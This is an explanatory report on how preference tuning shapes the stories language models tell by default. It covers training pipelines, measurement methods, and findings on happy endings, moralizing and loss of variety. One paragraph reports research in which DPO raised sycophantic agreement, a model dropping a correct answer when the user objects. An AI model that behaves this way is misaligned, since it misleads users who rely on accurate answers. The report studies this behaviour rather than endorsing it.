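# Preference tuning and the default plots, tone and morals of stories that language models tell about people

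## What is preference tuning, and what is a model's default story?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Preference tuning is a later part of its training, in which developers adjust the model using judgments about which of two or more answers is best. Most chatbots have gone through some version of it. Developers adopted it to make models more helpful and less offensive, but it affects everything a model writes, including the large amount of fiction people ask for.

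The prompt "write a story" specifies almost nothing, so the model has to supply a main character, a place, some trouble, an ending and, if there is one, a moral. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) sent this prompt and four close variants, such as "Please tell a story", to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, 1,000 times per prompt and model. In one story, from Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a solitary man called Elias, forty years in his post, climbs 212 steps every night to tend a captured scrap of nebula in a lighthouse. Lighthouses appear in about half of the 20,000 stories. The prompt didn't ask for any of these details or for the story's wistful tone. This report is about what a model fills in when a request leaves these choices open, and whether preference tuning changes it.

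### From predicting text to answering requests

Developers start from a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Given a request, a base model continues the words as it would any other document. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, described the company's base model GPT-3 in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) as "trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage". On a webpage, a line that asks for a story may well be part of a list of similar lines, so the model might continue with more requests instead of a story.

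Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) give an example of this in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog who travels through time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 returned three more story prompts instead of a story, one of them about a child with an imaginary friend. InstructGPT, which they built from GPT-3, wrote about a lost and exhausted frog who jumps into a time machine. They chose the prompt to show the contrast but did not hand-pick the outputs. A tuned model can also err the other way and treat a fragment as a question. In an example from RLHF Book's *Lecture 1*, a user types the first half of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, and Tülu 3 replies with a full sentence of its own and adds that Bush served two terms.

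Post-training is all the training that turns a base model into an assistant. In the InstructGPT recipe, it began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which contractors wrote good answers to requests and the model learned to imitate them. A model learns to answer requests mostly in this step.

Preference tuning came next. OpenAI's team of about 40 contractors ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same request from best to worst. The company used these rankings to train a second model, called the reward model, which takes a request and an answer and returns a number that is higher for answers the contractors would probably have liked. The language model then generated answers to many more requests, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring kinds of answer more probable, with a penalty for drifting too far from the SFT model. This is reinforcement learning from human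 feedback, or RLHF. A later and simpler method, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses pairs of answers to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model.

A rater's task is narrower than the phrase "human preferences" suggests. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF Book) describes an early Anthropic interface in which the rater holds a conversation with the model and must choose between two possible answers. The rater chooses a whole answer, so if two stories differ in their endings, prose and length, the data show which story was chosen but not which difference decided it. If a rater chooses a story for its cleaner sentences and it ends in a reconciliation, the choice unintentionally counts in favor of that ending too.

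Raters also disagree. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed about 73% of the time, and most comparisons had only one rater because of cost. The contractors were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they followed instructions written by OpenAI's researchers. Their work included fiction. Nearly 46% of the requests in the comparison data were for generated text of some kind, and one sample request, which the researchers made up to resemble real ones, is for a short story about a bear who goes to the beach, makes friends with a seal and returns home.

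Since 2022, many developers have added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answer, e.g. to a mathematics problem, without relying on anyone's taste. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest public account of a recent pipeline, used for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute released the training data and a copy of the model after each stage (a "checkpoint"), so a good deal of the research on stories relies on Olmo. The main Olmo 3 models go through SFT, then DPO, then RLVR.

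Some of the labels fit this pipeline loosely. The Olmo 3 base model has already seen instructions and worked-out reasoning late in its "base" training, so it is not purely a predictor of web pages. For the Think models, which reason at length before they answer, the developers built the preference data without raters. For each request, they took an answer from a strong model, Qwen3 32B, as the preferred one and an answer from a much weaker model in the same family, Qwen3 0.6B, as the rejected one. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026), the Instruct models, which answer directly, learned from pairs of this sort and from a roughly equal number in which GPT-4.1 acted as judge. The last stage of training for the Think models combines checkable rewards with scores from a judge model, including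 on ordinary chat. "Preference tuning" therefore means learning from comparisons, which for the Think models mostly do not record any person's preference.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that a base model learns to simulate many characters and that post-training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If they are right, a base model treats a request for a story as text that any sort of author might have written, while a tuned model responds as one particular character who has been asked to make up a story.

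### Defaults, shifts and collapse

We can learn little about a model from a single story, because the model picks each word partly at random and the same prompt produces a different text the next time. A model's narrative default is the probability distribution over the plots, tones, endings and morals it produces when the prompt leaves them open. Some writers call it a narrative prior. For one feature *f*, such as "the main character dies", and one open prompt *x*, the default is P(*f* | *x*), the probability that a story the model writes in reply to *x* has that feature. Researchers estimate it by generating many stories and counting those with the feature. If the main character dies in 140 stories out of 1,000, the estimate is 14%.

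The distribution depends on the model, the prompt and the sampling settings, so a model may have one default for "write a story" and a somewhat different one for "write a story for my daughter". It also doesn't measure ability. A model that nearly always ends on hope may still write a bleak ending if a user asks for one.

Training can change a default in two ways that are easy to confuse. A shift is a change in the typical story, for instance toward more hopeful endings. Mode collapse is a loss of variety, so that many samples follow the same few patterns. Four imaginary models that each write 100 stories from the same prompt illustrate the difference.

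| Imaginary model | Stories with a sad ending | Different plots among the 100 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 80 |
| B | 30 | 4 |
| C | 30 | 40 |
| D | 70 | 40 |

Models A and B write equally sad stories, but the same widower and the same unopened letter keep appearing in B's. A reader would notice this after twenty stories from each model, but not after one. B shows collapse relative to A, with no shift in its endings. Models C and D use the same number of plots, and their endings are equally mixed, but 30% of C's stories end sadly, compared with 70% of D's. D therefore shows a shift relative to C, without collapse.

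Shift and collapse are rarely separate in real models. A model that goes from 70 hopeful endings per 100 stories to 100 has shifted in tone, and it has also lost variety because every ending is now hopeful. Collapse can also cause a shift, since a model that falls back on four plots takes on whatever mood those plots have. A study that reports only average tone, or only similarity among samples, may miss one of the two changes.

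### Melodrama, tragedy and moralizing

Critics use these words to judge stories. To test whether a model's stories tend to fit any of them, we need features that two readers could mark in a text and mostly agree on. Suppose a farmer in a story refuses to leave his land while the river rises, and his daughter drowns.

Melodrama requires both intense emotion on the surface of the text and a clean division of the characters into innocent and wicked. Its characters weep, shout or announce their feelings, and its villains have no mixed motives. In a melodramatic version, the landlord opens the sluice out of spite and the farmer howls at the sky. Software can detect part of this. Psychologists separate the valence of an emotion (how positive or negative it is) from its arousal (how intense it is), and melodrama involves high arousal. *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a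 classifier that gives each sentence of a story one emotion label and then sorts the labels into conflict, surprise and curiosity, neutral, and a remainder. A high count of conflict sentences suggests melodrama, but a thriller would also score high, and the classifier does not identify villains.

A tragedy is defined by its plot and need not be intensely emotional. The main character's fortune falls, partly because of the character's own choices, and the ending neither restores the loss nor makes up for it. The farmer's story is tragic if his stubbornness kills the girl and the story stops there. It would be merely sad if a dam had burst without warning while they slept. If the story instead ends years later with him at peace, planting an orchard in her name, then the story arc (the rise and fall of his fortune from beginning to end) has turned upward again, and the story is one of consolation.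 Counting deaths, or even sad events, can therefore badly overstate how much tragedy a model writes.

Moralizing means stating a general lesson about how people ought to live, either in the narrator's voice or through a character whom the story plainly endorses. "He understood at last that no field is worth a life" is moralizing because the lesson applies to people in general, not only to the farmer. An editor could cut the sentence without losing an event. A theme that the reader has to infer does not count, and neither does one character's opinion of another. OpenAI's contractors marked whether each InstructGPT output "expresses moral judgment", which is a related yes-or-no label, but they applied it to every kind of answer, including advice. Ouyang and colleagues saw too few cases to find a reliable difference between models.

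### Which comparisons bear on cause

If a tuned model writes hopeful stories with a lesson at the end, whether we can attribute this to tuning depends on what we compare the model with. Li and colleagues made all the usual comparisons in one design, called a matched continuation test. They cut human short stories off at four points, from 40% to 90% of the way through, and had four successive Olmo checkpoints (base, SFT, DPO and RLVR) continue each opening. They compared these continuations with the rest of the original story.

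Comparing a tuned model with human writers can show a gap but gives very little evidence of its cause, which might be the base model's training data, the sampling settings or tuning. The size of the gap also depends on which human writers are chosen. In Li and colleagues' data, about 41% of sentences in stories from *The New Yorker* carried conflict, surprise or curiosity, against about 23% in stories from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish. A model that looks muted compared with the magazine could therefore look normal compared with the website.

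Comparing a tuned model with its own base model is better evidence, because the two share an architecture and pretraining data. A difference between them can be attributed to post-training as a whole, but not to preference tuning specifically, since SFT comes in between. The two models are also hard to prompt in the same way, because a base model often doesn't answer a bare request, as the French frog example shows. Li and colleagues gave their base model only the opening of the story, while the tuned checkpoints received it inside a chat message with instructions to continue in the same voice. They therefore treat the step from base to SFT as a change in both prompt format and training.

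The most direct way to study preference tuning is to compare a model after one training stage with the same model after the next, especially after SFT and then after DPO or RLHF. Both versions answer requests, and the later one is trained directly from the earlier one. But each stage combines a method with a set of data, and either can affect the result. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the Think and Instruct versions of Olmo 3, which go through stages with the same names but different data, and found that the two lose most of their variety at different stages. DPO may therefore be responsible for a change in one model but not in a closely related one.

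The effect of a training stage also depends on the stages before it. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, point out that researchers cannot separate the current stage's effect from the effects of earlier stages by studying a single sequence. They trained models on survey opinions using five different sequences. When they reversed the order of DPO and a reinforcement learning stage, the resulting models exaggerated the slant of their training data to different degrees.

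A firmer causal claim requires changing one part of the training and running it again. Blank and colleagues did this for sycophantic agreement, in which a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. In a small Olmo 3 model, the rate rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO, although the preference data contained no overt examples of this behavior. They then retrained on only the pairs that compared a strong model's answer with a weak model's, and the rate was 35%. When they swapped the labels so that the weak model's answers were preferred, the rate fell to 0.6%. The requests, texts and method stayed the same, so the direction of the preference must account for the difference. An equivalent experiment on fiction would keep the prompts and stories and reverse only which story in each pair is preferred.

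## How can a model's default stories be measured?

To estimate a narrative default, researchers have to collect stories and decide which have a given feature. Either step can make two models with the same defaults look different, or hide a real difference.

### Collecting the stories

The simplest method is to send a bare prompt many times, as Hamilton and Mimno did, so that every detail in the stories comes from the model. To check whether a detail was unusual, they compared its frequency with that in 2,700 contemporary novels. The name Elias occurs about 2,400 times per million words in the generated stories and fewer than three times per million in the novels. But the result applies only to that prompt, and a base model may not answer it. The generated stories also have no obvious human counterpart, because people seldom write a story without a subject in mind.

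Model stories can be compared with human ones by giving the model a premise taken from a human story. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) started from 10,272 published short stories, used Gemini 2.5 Flash to infer a writing prompt from each one, and gave the prompts to five models. Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?*, took 819 film plots from Wikipedia and had GPT-4 write its own synopsis for each from a disguised title, the genre and the initial setting. Because the premise is the same, a difference in endings can't come from people choosing sadder subjects. But the model doesn't choose the premise, and the human author never saw the prompt. If an inferred prompt includes an affair that ends in a killing, the model will write a killing, and the two versions will share a plot event that the model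 didn't choose.

Matched continuation holds even more constant, because people and models continue the same opening. The opening also sets the tone and topic, which leaves the model less room to follow its own habits. Li and colleagues therefore treat their estimates as a lower bound on what free writing would show. Even so, a default can show up within a sentence or two. In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the first part of Kafka's very short story "Give It Up!", in which a lost man asks a policeman the way to the station. Kafka's policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. GPT-4 continued the story 100 times and never wrote anything like that. In 50 versions the policeman tells the man to take the second left, in 18 he tells him to take the second right, and 16 versions mention a bakery.

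Another method measures a model's preferences without having it write a story. In *Style over Story* (2025), models select narrative elements from a list, in categories such as cultural context and narrative perspective. These selections may differ from what the models write when they aren't given a list.

### Scoring a pair of endings

Another approach would use the model's probabilities directly. A language model gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so it also gives one for any complete text. As *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) sets out, this is the product of the probabilities of the text's tokens, each given everything before it. Researchers could write two endings for one story, a hopeful one *H* and a bleak one *B*, and compute for each model, after the same opening *x*,

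L = ln P(*H* | *x*) − ln P(*B* | *x*).

The effect of tuning is then L for the tuned model minus L for the base model. In an invented example, the base model gives the hopeful ending a log probability of −205 and the bleak one −200, so L is −5. The tuned model gives them −190 and −198, so L is +8. The effect of tuning is therefore +13, a shift toward the hopeful ending. Because both models score the same two texts, a long sentence or rare word that lowers both models' scores by similar amounts mostly cancels out. This method doesn't require giving the base model instructions or classifying any endings.

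No published study appears to do this for story endings, but the components exist. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) computes the same log odds in 41 open models for 192 short passages, where the two candidates are single words for places, such as "box" and "basket". *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (2024) finds that log probabilities track how plausible an event is in both base and instruction-tuned models, but that tuning can make them less sensitive to plausibility. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) runs a tuned model's text through its base model and marks each position where the tuned model's choice is not among the base model's three most likely tokens. On a story, this would show where the two versions diverge.

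One pair tests only two texts, while a default covers every hopeful ending the model might write, so a study using this method would need many pairs by several writers. Tuning can also sharpen a model's preferences without changing their direction. If tuning only squared the probability of every text and rescaled the results to sum to one, an L of +4 would become +8, and a loss of variety would look like a shift toward hope. A change of sign is better evidence of a shift, because this kind of sharpening can't produce one. *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative* (Wagner, Keydar and Abend, 2026) used models as simulated readers of detective stories. It scored each model's guess at the culprit after every paragraph instead of using raw probabilities, because a model's stated probabilities may not be calibrated and log probabilities can become infinite.

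### Turning a story into data

Tian and colleagues label each whole plot with one of seven arcs. They expanded a five-part scheme by the novelist Kurt Vonnegut, following Reagan and colleagues (2016), who extracted arcs from how sentiment changes over the course of a text.

| Arc | Main character's fortune | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| Rags to riches | Gradual rise | High |
| Riches to rags | Gradual fall | Low |
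| Man in a hole | Fall, then rise | High |
| Double man in a hole | Fall, rise, fall, rise | High |
| Icarus | Rise, then sharp fall | Low |
| Cinderella | Rise, fall, rise | High |
| Oedipus | Fall, rise, fall | Low |

The story of the farmer and the flood is Riches to rags if it stops when his daughter drowns, and Man in a hole if it continues to the orchard. Sixteen annotators with a background in English or story analysis labeled 440 synopses, with three people labeling each one. Their agreement on arcs was 0.62 by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The arc labels are therefore usable, but a fair number are disputed.

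The same annotators marked five turning points: the opportunity that starts the story, the change of plans that defines the main goal, the point of no return, the major setback and the climax. For the farmer, these might be the flood warning, his decision to stay and build a wall, the departure of the last boat, the collapse of the wall and the drowning. Dividing each event's sentence number by the total number of sentences gives its position, so a climax at 0.9 comes nine tenths of the way through. These positions describe the story's pacing. The annotators' positions correlated at 0.90, though probably partly because the five points come in a fixed order. When Tian and colleagues tested how well people could identify the turning points, people were right 47% of the time on average. GPT-4 was right 25% of the time, and the best of the five models tested, all from 2024 or earlier, was right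 31% of the time. A study that uses a newer model to mark turning points would need to test it first.

Valence and arousal curves follow a story sentence by sentence. Tian and colleagues had GPT-4 identify the main character and supply three adjectives for that character's feelings in each sentence. They looked up the adjectives in the NRC VAD lexicon, a word list that scores valence and arousal from 0 to 1, and averaged the three scores. If "proud", "stubborn" and "anxious" had valences of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 (invented values), the sentence would score 0.47. Scoring inferred feelings avoids a common error of scoring the story's own words, where "the killer smiled" would be rated as cheerful. The final step, averaging the curves over many stories, can mislead. If valence rises steadily in half of a model's stories and falls at the same rate in the other half, the average curve is flat.

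Li and colleagues' emotion classifier also works sentence by sentence, choosing among 28 labels. Two groups of labels count as intense. Anger, annoyance, disapproval and disgust make up the conflict group, and confusion, curiosity, realization and surprise make up the other. Grief is in neither group, so a quiet story about a death can get a low score for emotional intensity. Li and colleagues took a classifier trained on Reddit comments and retrained it on literary sentences labeled by GPT-5.5. On 1,000 held-out sentences, it matched GPT-5.5's broad category 66% of the time and found only about half of the sentences in each intense group.

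Word lists and emotion labels can't detect a moral, so Russell and colleagues put closed questions to a model, such as how explicit a story's themes are on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-5.1 proposed the questions after comparing human and machine versions of the same premises, and Gemini 3 Flash answered 304 of them for each of 61,608 stories. Its answers were stable over five runs and agreed well with people's answers (kappa 0.84), but the human check covered only 240 answers, fewer than one per question. The questions were also selected to tell the sources apart, so the number of differences found is a poor measure of how different the stories are overall.

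### A worked estimate

Suppose a base model and its tuned version each write 400 stories, and a classifier labels 62% of the base model's endings and 86% of the tuned model's endings as happy. All the numbers in this example are invented. The gap is 24 points. Its standard error is

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 400 + 0.86 × 0.14 / 400) ≈ 0.030,

and 1.96 times this gives a 95% interval of about plus or minus 6 points, or roughly 18 to 30. Chance in the sampling is therefore a poor explanation for the gap. The calculation treats the stories as independent draws. If they come from 20 prompts with 20 stories each, stories from one prompt will resemble each other, and the interval for prompts in general will be wider.

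The classifier also makes mistakes. Say that it labels 90% of truly happy endings as happy (its sensitivity) and 80% of the other endings as not happy (its specificity). If the true share of happy endings is *p*, the observed share is 0.9*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*). Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (observed share − 0.2) / 0.7,

which is 60% for the base model and about 94% for the tuned model. The gap grows from 24 to 34 points, because random mislabeling makes any two groups look more alike. The interval grows too, to about plus or minus 8 points, even if we know the two error rates exactly.

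Li and colleagues made a similar correction to their emotion scores, and the gap between *The New Yorker* originals and the final Olmo model grew from 20 to 41 points. They conclude that classifier error can only make them underestimate the difference. That is true if the classifier is equally accurate on human and machine prose, but they tested it on literary sentences that included none of the models' continuations. In the invented example, suppose the base model's stories are messier and the classifier detects only 75% of their happy endings. The base model's true share of happy endings is then 76%, and the gap shrinks to 18 points. Researchers should therefore check the classifier against human readers separately for each model.

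### Measuring variety

Most measures of variety use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model computes from a text, designed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The simplest score is the mean pairwise distance. For stories with embeddings e₁, e₂ and so on, it is

the average, over all pairs, of 1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ).

The cosine is 1 for two embeddings that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones, so the score is the expected distance between two stories picked at random. It doesn't measure how many kinds of story there are. If 16 stories consist of two unrelated plots, each repeated eight times word for word, their score is 0.53, compared with 1 for 16 unrelated stories.

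The Vendi score addresses this by estimating an effective number of different stories. Researchers put the similarities between all *n* stories in a table, divide each entry by *n*, and compute the table's eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ, which sum to one and show how far the stories fall into separate groups. The score is

exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ).

It equals 1 if all the stories are identical, *n* if they are all unrelated, and 2 for the two repeated plots. Karouzos and colleagues report both measures for sets of 16 answers to each prompt.

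Variety within a story is a different matter. Li and colleagues embed each sentence, measure the jump from each sentence to the next, and compute the coefficient of variation:

CV = standard deviation of the jumps / mean of the jumps.

Four jumps of 1.0 give a CV of 0. Jumps of 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 1.6 have the same mean but a CV of about 0.35. A high value means the story stays on one subject for a while and then abruptly switches to another, whatever its overall speed. But much of the score depends little on narrative order. When Li and colleagues shuffled the sentences of the human continuations, the CV fell only from about 0.10 to 0.08.

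Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two collections, here human sentences *h* and model sentences *m*. With a function *k* that is large when two sentences are similar,

MMD² = average k(h, h′) + average k(m, m′) − 2 × average k(h, m).

If the two collections have the same distribution, the terms cancel and the result is about zero. The result is positive when sentences resemble others from their own collection more than those from the other one. Either a shift or a collapse can make it positive, since a model that wrote only in the average human style would also differ from the full human range. Li and colleagues therefore also report how much style varies from story to story, as a multiple of the variation among the human originals.

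Embeddings reflect topic and phrasing as well as plot, so Xu and colleagues counted repeated events. They split a story into segments, had a model write many continuations from points before each segment, and asked GPT-4 whether each continuation contained a similar event, ignoring names, specific objects and exact dates. For each point, they calculated −ln *p*, where *p* is the share of continuations that contained a similar event. The segment's uniqueness is the average of these values, with more weight on the earliest points. An event that recurs in half of the continuations scores 0.69, and one that recurs in 1 of 100 scores 4.6.

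Counts of distinct phrases can move in the opposite direction from all of these. On story prompts, Karouzos and colleagues found that a phrase count rose from 0.23 in the Olmo 3 base model to 0.80 in the final Think model, while mean embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The Kafka continuations show how this can happen. In one, a helpful policeman tells the man to walk two blocks and turn left at the bakery. In another, a helpful policeman tells him to take the second left and pass the old library. The directions share few phrases, but the event is the same. A model can word one event in many ways, so its phrasing can become much more varied without its plots doing so. The base model's count may also be low because base models tend to repeat phrases when sampled cautiously.

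### Settings and standards that change the result

**Sampling temperature.** A token's probability of being chosen is proportional to exp(zᵢ / T), where zᵢ is the model's raw score for the token and T is the temperature (*Creativity Has Left the Chat*, 2024). If two words have probabilities of 70% and 30% at T = 1, they have about 80% and 20% at T = 0.6, and 67% and 33% at T = 1.2. When one of the words leads to a reconciliation, changing the temperature changes the share of happy endings as well as how varied the stories are. Xu and colleagues used 1, because training fits the model's distribution at that setting. Karouzos and colleagues used 0.6 and Li and colleagues used 1.2, so the three studies' absolute figures are not comparable.

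**Length.** A cap on length can cut a story off before its ending, and longer stories have room for more reversals. Russell and colleagues repeated their test on stories matched in length, and their classifier separated human from machine stories equally well. Differences in sentence length are harder to correct for. Li and colleagues' base model wrote continuations of *The New Yorker* stories that averaged 498 words but only 12 sentences, or about 41 words per sentence, compared with about 16 in the originals. A 41-word sentence has more chances to contain something angry or surprising, so the shares of emotional sentences aren't quite comparable. Li and colleagues adjusted for the number of sentences, but that doesn't remove this problem.

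**Chat format.** To test the effect of the instructions alone, Li and colleagues gave their base model the same instruction to continue the story, as plain text. For *The New Yorker*, the instruction alone cut the variation in style from 3.0 times the human level to 0.7 times. The share of conflict, surprise and curiosity fell much less, from 79% to 69%, so a base-to-tuned comparison is safer for emotion than for style. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) uses a stricter control, giving base and tuned models byte-identical prompts so that only the weights differ. But the prompt format is meant for the tuned model, which might itself affect what the base model writes.

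Most of these embedding models were trained largely on web text, so they may make literary writing look more distant or more varied than it is. Li and colleagues repeated their style analysis with simple measures, such as comma counts, function words and average word length. By these measures, the final model varied 0.73 times as much as the human writers, compared with about 0.5 times using embeddings. The finding that the model varies less than people therefore seems more reliable than any estimate of how much less.

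Tian, Xu, Russell and Li and their colleagues all use a language model at some point in their measurements. Russell and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to answer their questions about the stories, a sixth of which it had written, although they hid the source of each one. A preference-tuned judge might label an ambiguous ending hopeful more often than a person would. If it did this mostly for stories written in a style like its own, high average agreement with people would not reveal the bias.

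**The human baseline.** Besides the choice between magazine and website writers, a human baseline makes variety hard to compare because a human collection has many authors and a model is a single source. A hundred stories by a hundred people will usually differ more than a hundred by one inventive person. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the five continuations that each checkpoint wrote for the same opening, which measures a model's variety against that of its earlier versions. Editors also select the stories in magazines and anthologies, perhaps partly because they are unusual, while the model's stories are unselected.

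## What plots, tones and morals do tuned models default to?

Almost every model the public uses to write fiction has gone through preference tuning, so the simplest way to describe tuned models' stories is to compare them with stories by people. These comparisons alone can't show that tuning caused any differences they reveal.

Bare prompts give the clearest view of default characters and settings. Hamilton and Mimno used the smaller models in each company's range: GPT-5.4-Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, a 7-billion-parameter Olmo and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The name "Elias" appears in 26.5% of the stories, "Mara" in 16.7% and "Elara" in 13.1%, and nearly half include a keeper of some kind. Clockmakers, bakers, fishermen, blacksmiths and innkeepers are also common, which suggests a peaceful, pre-modern village. Claude gave 56% of its stories the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". But Hamilton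 and Mimno counted names, places and jobs, and we can't tell from those counts what happens to the characters or what they learn. The main evidence on plots and endings comes from studies that gave a model the premise of a human story and compared its version with the original.

### Film plots by GPT-4

Tian and colleagues provide the best early evidence, from the June 2023 version of GPT-4. In the 440 synopses that their annotators labeled, the films and GPT-4's versions differed most clearly in these arcs:

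| Arc | Human synopses | GPT-4 synopses |
|---|---|---|
| Riches to rags (gradual fall) | 14.6% | 1.3% |
| Oedipus (fall, rise, fall) | 9.3% | 1.7% |
| Rags to riches (gradual rise) | 4.4% | 13.0% |

The first two arcs, which both end badly for the main character, together make up 23.9% of the human synopses and 3.0% of GPT-4's. If about half of the annotated synopses were GPT-4's, that is roughly 53 human stories against 7 from GPT-4, a difference far too large to attribute to chance. The most common arc among the films was Man in a hole (a fall, then a rise), and GPT-4 used it more than half the time. GPT-4 exaggerated a preference that filmmakers already had and nearly eliminated some of the alternatives.

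The two groups also differed in pacing. GPT-4 placed the opportunity, the change of plans and the point of no return about where the films did, but its major setback and climax came earlier. Tian and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 often introduced these two events briefly and resolved them quickly. The main character's feelings were more positive and less intense than in the films, and both gaps widened from the midpoint onward, when the character's problems would normally get worse.

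People labeled the arcs and turning points, so these results don't depend on a model judging model-written text. But the comparison covers only one model, now more than three years old, and a synopsis might leave out doubts and reversals that the same model would include in a full story. Tian and colleagues suggest that RLHF may explain the positive endings, but they didn't test a base model. GPT-4's plots became more varied when the prompt had it reason about story arcs, so the narrow range was at least partly a default rather than an inability.

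### StoryScope and five newer models

The most detailed comparison for current models is StoryScope, in which Russell and colleagues compared human stories with stories by Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The human stories came from anthologies in Books3, a large dataset of published books. Each model received the same 10,272 prompts, and there were 24 refusals in total. The stories average a little under 5,000 words, long enough for subplots and flashbacks.

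Russell and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to look for differences between human and machine stories, rather than choosing the differences in advance. They set aside 600 stories, one human version and five machine versions for each of 100 prompts. GPT-5.1 turned each story into a standard outline of features such as its characters, relationships, events, setting and order of telling, which removed most of the prose style. It then compared the outlines for the same prompt, with their sources hidden, and proposed multiple-choice questions that might tell the sources apart. Three rounds produced 408 questions, and merging near-duplicates left 304, which Gemini 3 Flash answered for every story.

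To test whether the answers captured real differences, Russell and colleagues trained a classifier to separate human from machine stories, using only the 257 questions that did not depend on prose style. The classifier scored 93.2% on stories it had not seen, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognizing human and machine stories. They also had Gemini rewrite clichés, purple prose and other typical flaws in 278 of its own stories. The score on these fell only from 95.5% to 93.9%, so the classifier must have been relying on more than phrasing.

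Thirty of the questions were "core" features, meaning that human and machine answers differed by at least a set amount and the five models gave fairly similar answers. The classifier scored 84.8% using only these questions. The machine figures below are averages over the five models.

| Core feature | Human stories | Machine stories |
|---|---|---|
| Narrator comments on the theme | 52% | 77% |
| Characters debate philosophical questions | 34% | 59% |
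| Main character's choice drives the resolution | 46% | 69% |
| Resolution comes through understanding or acceptance | 27% | 47% |
| Story treats the main character's choices as morally mixed | 59% | 38% |
| Emotion appears mostly through the body | 38% | 81% |
| Story names emotions outright | 29% | 8% |
| No subplots | 57% | 79% |

Machine stories also have a more continuous chain of cause and effect than human stories, with fewer jumps in time. A version of the farmer and flood story with all these features would stay with the farmer from the first rain to the last. His chest would tighten as he smelled the wet earth, he would decide for himself to leave, and he would come to accept the loss of his land while the narrator explained what land means. A human version would be more likely to include a subplot, such as the landlord's divorce, or to tell events out of order, for example by beginning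 at the funeral.

These are differences in frequency, and some are modest. Fewer than half of the machine stories resolve through understanding or acceptance, and the narrator comments on the theme in about half of the human-written stories.

### Happy endings

There is strong evidence that GPT-4 preferred happy endings in 2023. The evidence for newer models is weaker because the later studies measure related features of stories, not whether they end happily. None of StoryScope's core features measures this directly. A story that resolves through acceptance may end happily, but it may also end with a widow who accepts her husband's death and remains alone.

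Nonaka and Perry (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures*, compared the relationships between characters in science fiction stories by models and humans. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash each wrote about 250 stories, and the 168 human stories came from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly out-of-copyright books. Nonaka and Perry divided each story into short passages and linked any two characters who appeared in the same one. A sentiment classifier marked each link +1 or −1, depending on whether the passages the two characters shared were positive or negative overall. About 47% of the links were positive in the human stories (an average of −0.06), compared with 62% to 83% in the models' stories (averages of 0.24 to 0.66).

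This difference is large, but it partly reflects the choice of human stories, since older magazine science fiction has a lot of invasions and shipwrecks. The method also scores the mood of a passage rather than the relationship itself, so two friends attacked by a monster can get a negative link. The results show that the models' characters spend more of their time together in pleasant circumstances. This fits Tian and colleagues' findings, but the results don't show how the stories end.

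Co-writing allows a closer comparison because a person and a model contribute to the same story. In *Directional Alignment and Narrative Agency in Human-LLM Co-Writing* (2026), the models' turns were close to neutral, with an average valence of 0.004, and the people's were slightly negative, at −0.089. The gap is statistically reliable but small, at less than a quarter of the typical variation from turn to turn. *Humans Introduce, Models Elaborate* (Fundal, Bizzoni and colleagues, 2026) lists the models as GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5, and adds stories by pairs of people and by pairs of models. The average gap in valence between partners was 0.041 for two people, 0.028 for two copies of the same model, and 0.060 for a person and a model. A person and a model therefore differed more in tone than two people did, but only moderately.

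GPT-4's cheerfulness therefore seems to persist in some form in models from 2024 and 2025, since the direction is the same in each comparison. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) describes a similar mood in GPT-4o mini's stories about different countries, where the main character usually restores a community to some of its former glory. But none of these later studies counts happy and unhappy endings, so they can't show whether a 2026 model avoids unhappy endings as consistently as GPT-4 did. The small gap in co-writing is also a poor guide to endings, because models might write the middle of a story in nearly the same tone as people and still end it happily.

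### Tragedy

In a tragedy, the main character helps to cause a fall that nothing later makes up for. Tian and colleagues' arcs record the fall but not its cause, so the two falling arcs above, which cover 3.0% of GPT-4 synopses and 23.9% of human ones, would include some stories that are merely sad. Even so, GPT-4 could hardly have written many tragedies.

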